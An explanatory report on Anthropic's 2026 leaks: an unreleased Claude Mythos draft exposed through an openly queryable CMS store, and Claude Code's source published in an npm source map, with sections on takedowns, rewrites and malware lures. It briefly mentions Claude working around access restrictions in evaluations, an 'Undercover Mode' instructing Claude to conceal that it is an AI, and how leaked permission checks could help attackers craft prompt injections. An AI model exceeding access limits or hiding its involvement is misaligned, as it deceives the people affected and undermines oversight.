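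Another file, a PDF, described a two-day, invitation-only retreat for the chief executives of European companies. It was to be held in the English countryside at an 18th-century manor that is now a hotel and spa. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend, and guests would get to try unreleased Claude capabilities. The PDF did not name the other guests. Anthropic told Fortune that the retreat was one of a series.

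### How an unpublished file can be public

Staff who run a company website write posts and upload images in a content management system (CMS), which keeps everything in one store. The website's server builds pages from that store. Visitors browsing the site find only what those pages link to, but the store may also answer requests sent to it directly, in which case people can retrieve files that the website doesn't link to.

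Neither Anthropic nor Fortune named the CMS. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, by an outside developer, identified it as Sanity, a commercial product, from the addresses of images on Anthropic's site. In Sanity, images and posts become public in different ways.

Suppose an employee uploads a chart for an announcement planned for next month. According to Sanity's *Keeping your data safe*, the chart gets a web address, and anyone with the address can open the file. The address contains a long code calculated from the file's contents, so guessing it is impractical. But if the company has left the store open to anonymous queries, an outsider can request a list of all the images in it, find the chart's address and open the file, even though no page on the website shows the chart.

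The employee then writes the post. While it is a draft, its internal identifier begins with "drafts.", and Sanity hides it from anyone who isn't logged in. When the employee presses "publish", Sanity saves a version without that prefix, which anyone can now request from an open store. The company's own server controls whether the post also appears on the website, which may not have a page for it yet. The employee checks the site, doesn't see the post and reasonably assumes that nobody else can either.

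This is probably what happened to the Mythos post. Its identifier, "featureMythos", lacked the prefix, so someone had apparently published it in the CMS before the website had a page for it. The developer at iter.ca reached the same conclusion. Fortune's explanation, that uploads were public unless someone marked them private, fits the images and PDFs better than it fits the post.

### How long the files were open

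Someone at Anthropic created and last edited the Mythos post on 13 March, according to records that iter.ca examined. Outsiders could therefore have read it for up to 13 days. The other files may have been publicly accessible for much longer, since many belonged to old posts, but nobody has published their dates.

Nolan reported that Anthropic stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents after Fortune alerted it on 26 March. This fix seems to have been incomplete. The developer at iter.ca found that Anthropic had deleted the post but that the CMS still held earlier revisions, which anyone could read by adding a date to the request. The CMS keeps revisions for a year by default on enterprise plans. The developer emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. that day and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, the company had turned off all anonymous access.

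By then the post was already circulating. A copy archived by a user called M1Astra included the store's raw query response, so whoever made the copy had queried the store directly. Accounts differ on who found the files first. Quartz credits Fortune's reporter, Nolan, but Nolan wrote that Pauwels and Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had located the documents separately.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a review of the incident. VPN Central's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos leak reveals a stronger AI model* noted that the company had given no full timeline or list of exposed files and had not said whether anyone besides journalists had read them. Anthropic has been more open about its models' mistakes. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked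 around access restrictions, and it follows similar reports from July and September. A similar report on the file store could have shown whether an employee published the post too early and, if the access logs survive, how many outsiders read it.

### Anthropic's explanation and its critics

Anthropic blamed the exposure on "human error in the CMS configuration". It told Nolan that the error was unrelated to Claude, its Cowork agent or any of its other AI tools. Reporters had reason to ask because the company had boasted of automating much of its software development with AI agents. Anthropic also said that the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

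No later report contradicts Anthropic on those systems, but the Mythos post described the company's plans more accurately than the label "early drafts" suggests. The limited release on 7 April kept the name Mythos and went first to defenders, as the draft had said it would. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) lists these as large technology and security firms, plus roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The main difference was that the drafts had described a gradual expansion of access through Anthropic's developer platform, whereas by April the company had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview.

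Critics saw the exposure as a sign of careless security. Five days later Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) said this deepened questions about operational security at a company that presents itself as the safety-first lab. DPEX Network's *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic’s Secrets* found it ironic that the public learned of a model meant to improve cybersecurity through a security failure. In April, after outsiders managed to use Mythos Preview itself, Fortune (2026) wrote that security breaches had plagued the model's release from the start.

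The criticism is fair when applied to the website. Anthropic knew that the announcement was sensitive and put it in a data store that the public could query. The mistake is weaker evidence about how the company protects its models, because an off-the-shelf publishing tool probably has little in common with the systems that store model weights.

Companies more experienced at keeping products secret have made similar mistakes. Nolan recalled that in 2018 Apple revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch through its sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages for search engines. Like Anthropic's store, the sitemap was publicly accessible. In late 2025 Apple left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store site, so anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code. That error is closer to Anthropic's with Claude Code. Google has left internal documentation at public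 addresses, and misconfigured servers run by other companies have exposed data from Tesla vehicles.

### The fall in cybersecurity shares

Fortune published its report after US markets closed on Thursday. By 15:15 GMT on Friday, shares in CrowdStrike were down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). Nolan later reported falls of between 5% and 11% for seven companies, including these four. Investors worried that more capable AI would reduce demand for traditional security products.

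Shares fell broadly that day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Reels as Iran War Shatters Its Portfolio Defenses* (2026) described a "full-blown rout" as efforts to end the war failed. The S&P 500 fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 2.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). The seven security companies fell roughly 3 to 9 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. This gap probably overstates the effect of the leak, because shares that usually swing more than the index would have fallen by more than 2.1% anyway.

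Financial economists measure such effects with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with its normal return. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that the method needs a period short enough to contain no other material news. That rules out a precise figure for 27 March. The leak still seems to have caused much of the extra fall. Security companies' shares fell more than twice as far as the Nasdaq on the first trading day after the report, and Bloomberg attributed the drop to Fortune's article, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*.

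Investors were probably reacting to the model rather than to Anthropic's carelessness, because the same shares also fell after announcements that Anthropic had planned. In February the company launched a tool that scans code for flaws. The following Monday, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10%, and Tenable 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026). Two days after the official Mythos announcement in April, security shares dropped again, with CrowdStrike down 7%. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* linked the drop to Anthropic's disclosures about what the model could find. If the draft had stayed private, investors would probably have reacted the same way in April, so the leak mostly brought part of that reaction forward by about two weeks.

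The iShares cybersecurity fund, which had lost about 4%, recovered within a week, according to TradingPedia (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that by 21 May the Global X Cybersecurity fund was up 26% for the month, its largest monthly gain ever.

Some analysts had said at the time that the market was overreacting. The bank Berenberg called the wider sell-off "harsh", arguing that Claude's existing security features competed in only about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova reported for the investment site Oninvest that Todd Weller of the investment bank Stephens thought investors were misreading the news and should buy. Berenberg was right about the shares but underestimated the model, expecting "incremental advances". By 7 April Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously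 unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

### What outsiders gain from a description

The share prices show that a description of an unreleased model can be worth money to traders. Anyone who read the post between 13 and 26 March could have bet against cybersecurity companies before the news broke. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a trader who did so would have had good reason to keep quiet.

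Competitors learned that Anthropic had finished training a model above Opus that was strong in coding and cybersecurity and expensive to run. They also learned that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, which suggested that competitors had some time. Knowing this was useful to any company planning its own launch. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already completed the first stage of training a rival model, codenamed "Spud". But the draft would not have helped anyone build such a model, because the reported parts do not describe how Anthropic trained Mythos.

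Attackers gained even less from the draft, since the reported passages reveal no software flaws or way to access the model. The retreat PDF may have been more useful to them, because someone who knew the venue, programme and host could write a convincing fake invitation to a chief executive or turn up in person.

The leak arguably benefited the public. After Fortune asked about it, Anthropic confirmed, 12 days before the official announcement, that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". This gave companies that depend on vulnerable software a little more warning, though they could do little to prepare for this particular model without access to it.

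### AI tools as finders of exposed files

A store with thousands of forgotten banners used to be partly protected because it was tedious to search. Nolan argued that coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex weaken this protection. They can write scripts that collect every public file, spot patterns in file names that a person might miss, and pick out related documents.

The developer at iter.ca did some of this with Anthropic's own model, Claude. The developer worked out which CMS the company used, found the project's identifier in an image address, and asked Claude to try sending requests to the store. Claude fetched the content. The developer had supplied the important clues, and there is no report that an AI tool made the original discovery. But Claude saved the developer the work of learning how to query an unfamiliar system, and it could do the same for someone with worse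 intentions. A model can also read all 3,000 files and pick out the two or three that matter, so a company can't count on a sensitive draft going unnoticed among old logos.

### Private by default, with regular checks from outside

Anthropic should have closed the store to anonymous queries from the start. The website's server would then have logged in with a secret key, fetched what it needed for public pages and passed only that on to visitors. According to iter.ca, the site already built its pages on the server, and visitors' browsers never contacted the store. Anonymous access therefore served no purpose, and the company could turn it off overnight.

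A private store would have hidden the Mythos post even after an employee published it too early. It would not fully protect images and PDFs, because Sanity still delivers an ordinary uploaded file to anyone who has its address. To protect a file like the retreat PDF, staff would need to use storage that controls access to each file, or keep the PDF out of the CMS.

Settings can also change without anyone intending it. Sanity's *Datasets* warns that private stores on a trial account become public again when the trial ends. Nothing suggests this happened to Anthropic, but a company that checks its settings only once could miss such a change.

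A script running outside the company's network, without a login, could repeat the check every day. It would list everything it can in the store and alert someone to anything the live website doesn't link to. It should also request old revisions, which Anthropic's first fix missed. Staff would have to clear out the forgotten banners first, because an alert about one new draft is easy to overlook among 3,000 others. They could also publish a dummy post in the CMS without giving it a page on the website, and have the script raise an alarm if it can read the text.

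## Claude Code's source code in a public package, February 2025 and March 2026

Anthropic has accidentally published the source code of Claude Code at least twice, on the tool's launch day in February 2025 and on 30 March 2026, four days after Fortune reported on the Mythos draft. Both times the code was in a source map inside the npm package that customers install. The 2026 map contained about 512,000 lines of code, including features Anthropic had not announced and comments about unreleased models.

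### What a source map contains

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which they can state what kind of data each variable holds. A build program called a bundler converts the files to plain JavaScript, combines them, and shrinks them by removing comments and line breaks, shortening names and dropping code that can never run.

Suppose a shop has a three-line program, sale.js, that prints the share of the price customers pay during a sale:

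```
// Spring sale: do not announce before May
const discount = 0.2;
console.log(1 - discount);
```

A bundler might compress this to one line and add another that names the source map:

```
const a=.2;console.log(1-a);
//# sourceMappingURL=sale.min.js.map
```

The comment has gone, and "discount" has become "a". But the bundler also writes the map, which contains both:

```
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["sale.js"],
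  "sourcesContent": ["// Spring sale: do not announce before May\nconst discount = 0.2;\nconsole.log(1 - discount);"],
  "names": ["discount"],
  "mappings": "MACMA,KACN,cAAgBA"
}
```

The "mappings" entry links positions in the compressed program to positions in the original. Its first group of letters, "MACMA", links the seventh character of the compressed line, where "a" first appears, to the seventh character of the second line of sale.js, where "discount" begins. When the compressed program crashes, programmers can use these links to find where the crash occurred in the original code.

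The "sourcesContent" entry holds the full text of each original file, with "\n" marking each line break. A short script can rebuild the original files by creating one for each name under "sources" and filling it with the matching text. This takes seconds, even for 1,900 files. The entry is optional, and without it an outsider would learn only the names of the files and variables.

Only programmers need the map. UnveilTech's *Source maps in production* notes that error-monitoring services can use maps to make crash reports readable, so a company can benefit from its maps while keeping them private. Bundlers can also put the whole map, in encoded form, in the last line of the program instead of naming a separate file there. Excluding map files from a package does not remove this "inline map", because it is part of the program file.

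### How a map gets into a package

A bundler usually writes the source map into the same folder as the program, so Claude Code's `cli.js.map` would sit next to `cli.js`. If the project relies on an ignore list, npm includes the map in the package unless the list has a line such as `*.map`, which engineers call failing open.

A programmer writes an allow list in the "files" field of package.json, the project's settings file. A new map stays out of the package unless the list names it, but if the list names a whole folder, npm packs everything in that folder, including any map. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* quotes the software engineer Gabriel Anhaia, who warned that one mistake in either kind of list "can expose everything".

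Claude Code's programmers used the safer approach elsewhere. According to *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, the harness treats a tool as unsafe to run in parallel with others unless its programmer has marked it as safe. If the programmer forgets, Claude Code just runs more slowly.

### The launch-day exposure in February 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Code on 24 February 2025. The same day, a developer found an inline source map of about 18 million characters in the npm package. The usual encoding makes text about a third longer, so the decoded map was probably around 13.5 MB, less than a quarter the size of the 2026 map.

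Anthropic pulled the package within about two hours. CodePawl (2026) reported in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* that Anthropic also purged npm's cache. But people who had already installed the tool had the map on their own computers. One of them recovered the deleted map from the undo history of the text editor Sublime Text. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the code showed how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic later took the public code down.

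There may have been another exposure before March 2026. CodePawl lists one around September 2025, and InfoQ says the March exposure was reportedly the third. Neither gives a version number or other evidence, and Axios counted only two.

### Version 2.1.88

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code at 22:36 UTC (mid-afternoon in California) on 30 March 2026, according to the npm records in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026). The package included cli.js.map, a 59.8 MB file. CodePawl reported the same size as 57 MB, using a slightly larger unit.

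Chaofan Shou announced the discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time the next day, according to VentureBeat (2026), almost ten hours after the release. cloudmagazin (2026) describes Shou as a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the blockchain security company Fuzzland. Shou's post drew millions of views, and within hours others had put copies of the code on GitHub.

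Most reports put the code at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code*, a guide to the code, counts 1,902 files and 513,000 lines.

The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Anthropic removed the version from npm, but the exact time does not seem to be public. The package was still there when CodePawl wrote about it on 31 March. Later that day, at 23:32 UTC, Anthropic published version 2.1.89, just under 25 hours after the faulty one. VentureBeat had been advising users to go back to version 2.1.86, so there was probably no corrected version yet when it wrote. The package was therefore available for at least ten hours and probably no more than about a day. Anyone who installed it through npm during that time also downloaded the map.

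### Whether the code was in the map or in a cloud archive

Axios reported that the map pointed to a zip archive containing the source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. InfoQ and BeyondMachines gave the same account. But Trend Micro and cloudmagazin found that the map itself contained the code, in its "sourcesContent" field, although both also mention cloud storage.

The source map contained the code, so nobody needed a separate archive to get it. CodePawl described the full source as "extractable in seconds" and listed the sizes of individual files. According to Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means*, the owners of several public copies said they had derived them from cli.js.map.

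Shou's post linked to an archive, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026), but it is less clear who uploaded it. The claim that the map referred to an archive seems to come from Shou, since SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* reports that The Register credited Shou with it. The archive was on R2, a storage service that Cloudflare rents to the public, so Shou could have rebuilt the files from the map and uploaded them to make them easier to download. Later reports may then have confused the link in the post with a link in the map.

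No published evidence settles whether Anthropic left an archive on open storage. If it did, that was a separate mistake, and removing the package from npm would not have fixed it.

### What went wrong

Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Nobody did break in, but the statement leaves out what the person did and why nothing caught the error.

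Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who had also located the Mythos files, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. He said large companies usually require several checks before code goes out, but at Anthropic a single wrong setting or click had apparently been enough. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards.

Paz was judging from outside and offered no direct evidence of a shortcut, so Anthropic's denial is the better evidence on that point. But if staff followed the normal process, that process allowed a 60 MB debugging file to reach the public, which does not reflect well on the safeguards.

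NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* partly blamed Bun, the software that Anthropic owns and uses to bundle Claude Code. Users had reported that Bun produced source maps even with development mode turned off (bug 28001). NodeSource argued that this bug created the source map and that Anthropic then failed to exclude it from the package.

Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, rejected this explanation. He wrote that the bug "has nothing to do with claude code" in a reply reproduced in AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside*. The bug affected Bun's server for web pages. Anthropic does not use that server to build Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands.

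Sumner had an interest in defending Bun, but the proposed fix supports his reply. *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026) dates from 11 March, almost three weeks before the exposure. It changes how Bun bundles and serves web pages so that visitors don't receive the source maps, and it contains nothing about npm packages. NodeSource itself concluded that whoever ran Claude Code's releases was mainly responsible.

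Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also ruled out a fault in the tools and called the exposure a developer error, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. He gave the most specific explanation from inside the company in a post quoted in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, saying that part of the release was done by hand and should have been better automated. He did not describe the manual step, which could have been choosing a build option, deleting the map or uploading the right folder.

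Cherny added that such mistakes are never one person's fault and come from "the process, the culture, or the infra". His explanation fits the evidence better than Anthropic's phrase "human error", because anyone who repeats a manual step often enough will eventually get it wrong. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, blamed "process errors" related to the company's fast release cycle, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. Versions 2.1.88, 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 came out on three consecutive days, according to npm records.

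Anthropic has given few details about the fixes. Cherny wrote that the team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and was working on a couple more, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic now checks the finished package or has only automated the step that failed.

### What readers learned from the code

Some developers thought the exposure revealed little. One developer quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because customers had always received the compressed program. Engineer's Codex agreed that many of Claude Code's instructions to the model had already been readable in the package.

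This is largely true of the features that customers were already using. But AkitaOnRails explains that before release, Anthropic's build sets the switches for many unfinished features to "false". The bundler can drop the code behind those switches because it can never run. The map included the original files, with that code and the programmers' comments, so readers learned the most about what Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

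#### The permission system

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so it needs rules about what the model may do without asking. The exposed code contained about 40 tools, each with its own permission check. *Inside Claude Code* describes three layers of permissions and seven modes, with rules that can come from eight sources. Before running a command, the harness analyses the command's structure to work out what it would do. VentureBeat counted more than 2,500 lines of code just for checking commands. The harness can also ask Claude in a separate query whether a command is safe, according to Engineer's Codex.

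VentureBeat warned that attackers could use the exposed code to design projects that trick Claude Code into running harmful commands. Claude Code's checks on commands run on the user's own computer, so a determined attacker could already have studied them in compressed form. The original names and comments reduce the time and skill needed to find a command that the checks miss.

#### Unreleased features

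AkitaOnRails counted 44 feature flags for functions that seemed ready but Anthropic had not shipped. KAIROS, which drew the most attention, is a mode in which Claude Code keeps running in the background and decides for itself when to act. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to check whether anything is worth doing. If an action would hold up the user for more than 15 seconds, the harness postpones it. KAIROS can send notifications to the user's phone, and it keeps a daily log that it can add to but not erase.

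A related process, autoDream, merges new information into Claude's notes from earlier sessions and deletes facts that newer facts contradict. It runs only if at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since its last run. Another feature, ULTRAPLAN, sends a difficult planning task to a model on Anthropic's servers for up to 30 minutes and lets the user approve the plan in a browser. The code also included BUDDY, a virtual pet with 18 possible species. Its teaser was scheduled for 1–7 April, so the exposure revealed it a day early.

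Competitors could see working versions of features Anthropic was building and copy the ideas before launch. However, features in code do not always reach customers, and one on Axios' list, remote control from a phone or browser, was already available.

Readers also found an undisclosed "Undercover Mode", which applies when Anthropic's employees use Claude Code to contribute to public software projects. The harness adds instructions for Claude not to mention internal codenames or unreleased version numbers, or reveal that it is an AI. Many commentators found it ironic that Anthropic had built a system to prevent leaks and then published its code by accident. But the instruction to hide the AI's involvement was arguably the more important discovery, because the people who run those projects may want to know when an AI has helped write a contribution.

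#### Models

The code contained several model codenames, including Capybara, Fennec and Numbat. Fennec was apparently Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released. Numbat had not yet launched, since a comment marked a section of code for removal "when we launch numbat".

VentureBeat and InfoQ took Capybara to be a variant of Claude 4.6, while Engineer's Codex took it to be Mythos. Engineer's Codex is more likely to be right, because Anthropic's draft announcement had used both names for the same model. Paz told Nolan that the code was further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara, possibly in a fast and a slow version.

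According to one comment, the eighth version of Capybara made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the fourth version. The draft announcement, as reported, had not included these figures. The reports do not explain how Anthropic measured them, so they cannot be compared with those for other companies' models. But the figures showed competitors that Anthropic's new model had become less reliable in one respect during development, which a company would not normally announce.

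### What the package did not contain

The package did not contain any model weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Someone who copied all 512,000 lines of code would still need an Anthropic account to use Claude, or would have to connect the harness to another company's model.

Anthropic also said that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, such as passwords and access keys. This is credible because thousands of people searched the code within hours, and someone would probably have announced finding a working key or customer records. Source code also would not normally contain customers' conversations, although programmers sometimes leave keys in it by mistake.

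Paz was more worried that sophisticated attackers could use internal details, such as how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers, to understand how the company deploys its models and then try to get around its safeguards. The code included the address of a staging site for employees, so an attacker would know where to look for a missing access check.

### Why the first exposure did not prevent the second

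Anthropic had 13 months between the two exposures to add a check for source maps. It has not said whether it tried or, if it did, why the check failed, though the public record suggests some reasons.

The 2025 source map was inside the program file, while the 2026 map was a separate file. Turning off inline maps after the first exposure would not have kept a separate map out of the package. NodeSource reports that Claude Code had also switched its bundler to Bun. A setting made for the old bundler would have had no effect on the new one, but a check on the finished package would have worked with either.

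Anthropic did have at least one automatic check, but according to *Reading Leaked Claude Code Source Code*, it searched the build's output for model codenames. The programmers had encoded the names of BUDDY's species so that the search would not mistake a pet's name for a model's. Yet the map contained "Capybara" in plain text, in the instructions for Undercover Mode. Either the search did not cover the map or someone published the package without running the search. A likely explanation is that the search examined only cli.js, from which the bundler had already removed those instructions.

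The company may also have seen little need for a stronger check. Its programmers knew that customers could already read the compressed program, and CodePawl argued that source code in an npm package therefore isn't a security vulnerability. The February 2025 version was also only hours old when Anthropic withdrew it. By March 2026, however, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, according to ITPro, and its source files contained much more that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

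### Checks on the finished package

The simplest protection is an allow list that names each file customers need, such as cli.js, rather than whole folders. With such a list, npm would have left cli.js.map out of version 2.1.88 even if the bundler had created it by mistake. Anthropic could also have the bundler write its maps to a separate, private folder, so that a mistake in the list would not expose them.

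An allow list would not have stopped the 2025 exposure, because the package must include cli.js and the inline map was part of that file. To catch one, a script needs to examine the finished archive. It can run "npm pack", compare the file names with the expected list, and search each file for the text that introduces an inline map. It should also search every file for codenames, since Anthropic's existing search would have caught the 2026 map if it had covered the whole package. InfoQ suggests "npm pack --dry-run", which lists the contents without creating the archive, so it would reveal an extra file but not an inline map.

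An alarm on package size can catch mistakes that nobody thought to search for. Claude Code's main program file was about 13 MB, and the source map was more than four times as large. A script that compared each release with the previous one and raised an alarm at, say, 20% growth would have flagged it. In February 2025 there was no earlier public version to compare against, so Anthropic would have needed to set a size limit in advance.

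These checks help only if a failure stops the release. A team that publishes every day can easily miss a warning in a log, and an employee can forget to do a manual inspection. NodeSource recommends that the automated build fail whenever a map file appears in the package. As with model weights, only the release system should hold the publishing credentials, and it should publish the exact archive that it checked.

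## What happened to the Claude Code source after it was public

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 of Claude Code within about a day, but by then people had copied its source code to GitHub. The company used copyright law to have copies removed, at first along with thousands of projects that contained none of the leaked code. In July 2026 researchers were still studying a copy, and a rewrite of the program in other languages remained public. Even so, the lasting harm to Anthropic seems to have been small.

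### How many copies people made

Most published figures count forks, which are copies of a GitHub repository that other users make in their own accounts, usually with one click. Fork counts leave out people who only downloaded the files and include people who forked the repository and never looked at the code again.

*Inside Claude Code* reports that the source had been forked more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic acted. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, puts the number at 41,500 and says copies had also reached decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices.

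GitHub's figure was much lower. When Anthropic complained about one well-known copy, nirholas/claude-code, GitHub put its entire network of forks at 8,100 repositories, according to a PCMag report reproduced in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. If the counts above 40,000 are right, most of those forks must have been outside this network.

Some of the 40,000 may have been forks of Claw-Code, a project that rewrote Claude Code in Python. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes the repository's disclaimer, which says it is "now centred on Python source rather than the exposed TypeScript snapshot". The word "now" suggests that the repository first held the leaked files. People who forked it later would have got the rewrite, so the 40,000 figure is better evidence of interest than of the number of leaked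 copies. Anthropic eventually identified 97 repositories by address, which is a minimum for that number.

### A copyright notice that removed too much

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, lets a copyright holder ask a site such as GitHub to remove material without first going to court. The site has a strong incentive to comply quickly, and users who think the claim is wrong can send a counter-notice.

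GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would no longer automatically disable forks along with the original repository unless the notice explicitly included them. But a copyright holder can still include a large network without listing every fork, by alleging that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the original. Anthropic sent such a notice in March 2025, two weeks after the first Claude Code exposure. Because the network had more than 100 members, GitHub applied the notice to all 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). Another Anthropic notice that month listed every known fork, and GitHub disabled 15.

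A similarly general claim seems to have caused the error in 2026. Anthropic's notice listed nirholas/claude-code and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories after acting on a claim that many other forks infringed too, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Jenkins explains that many were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. The leaked copy was probably connected to that repository, so a claim about the copy's "network" also covered people who had never touched the leaked code.

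One of them was a developer known as Theo. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that his fork contained only a proposed edit to a skill, a set of instructions that Claude can load for a particular task. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA.

Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the others. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider takedown was "not intentional", and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake". Their explanations are believable, since Anthropic had nothing to gain from blocking people who were contributing to its own project. The company could have avoided the mistake by listing exact addresses and making no claim about the remaining forks.

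Some reports made the takedown sound more successful than it was. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code*, said more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the source code were removed, but many of the repositories contained neither. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reported over 8,100 separate takedown requests, which is implausible because GitHub received only 2,661 DMCA notices in 2025, according to figures Jenkins cites. Those notices affected 47,288 repositories, about six times as many as Anthropic's request briefly disabled.

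### Claw-Code and the question of copyright

While Anthropic was pursuing exact copies, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight. Jin published the result as Claw-Code, and a version in the language Rust followed. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project gathered about 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within days. Jin said that free credit from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had helped with the work.

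To have Claw-Code removed, Anthropic would first need to own the copyright in Claude Code. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. heise online concluded that Anthropic's legal position was shaky.

The 90% figure does not determine whether copyright protects the code. The US Copyright Office looks at whether a person or the AI system determined the creative elements of a work. In *Thaler* the applicant had named a machine as the only author, whereas Anthropic's programmers tell Claude what to build, then select, edit and arrange the results. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) also caution in *SDAD*, a paper on software development with AI agents, that press coverage and forum posts are no substitute for an audited study of how much of the code AI wrote.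 Anthropic probably owns the copyright in at least the parts that people wrote or substantially reworked, but a court could find long passages unprotected.

Even if Anthropic owns the code, Claw-Code may not infringe its copyright. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the ideas behind it, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. Closely translating the original into another programming language is much riskier. To show that they haven't copied, companies sometimes use a "clean room". One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description.

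Claw-Code's developers describe it as a clean-room project, but it is unclear what that means when an AI tool rewrites the code. If the same model reads the leaked files and then writes the Python, the new code was not written independently of the original. According to the project, independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code. Jenkins replies that this remains "legally untested" without a direct comparison, and suggests that Claw-Code may be a derivative work, which would normally need Anthropic's permission. US courts have allowed some copying to make programs work together, but it is uncertain whether those rulings would cover a substitute for the whole product.

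Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April, and Barbaste and colleagues listed it among current coding tools in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cited the rewrite as evidence that leaked code now spreads faster than anyone can contain it. AI tools make leaks harder for developers to contain. Programmers could always rewrite leaked software by hand, but rewriting the core of a program this large would have taken far longer than a night.

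### Malware disguised as the leaked code

Within 24 hours, criminals were taking advantage of people's search for copies. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes GitHub repositories that claimed to offer the leaked source and "unlocked enterprise features". Some appeared near the top of Google's results for phrases such as "leaked Claude Code source". People who ran the downloaded file infected their computers with two pieces of malware, Vidar and GhostSocks. Vidar steals cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers and the tokens that keep users logged in to websites. GhostSocks lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

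Trend Micro traced the files to a campaign that had probably been running since February and had imitated more than 25 software brands, including GitHub Copilot and a voice changer. The operators used disposable accounts and opened another when GitHub removed one. They did not need Anthropic's code, because after the leak they only had to put a new name on their existing malware.

The known scale of the Claude Code lure was modest. Trend Micro found 104 repositories created in the week after the leak with related keywords, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. It did not report how many people installed the malware. Those two could still have reached many victims if they ranked highly in search results. Programmers are attractive targets because their computers often hold keys to their employers' systems.

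### Whether the code helped attackers

The exposed code could in principle help someone attack Claude Code's users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that attackers can more easily get around defences against prompt injection if they know where the program applies them. (In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that the model follows them instead of the user's.) Trend Micro gave a similar warning, though it sells products that protect against such attacks.

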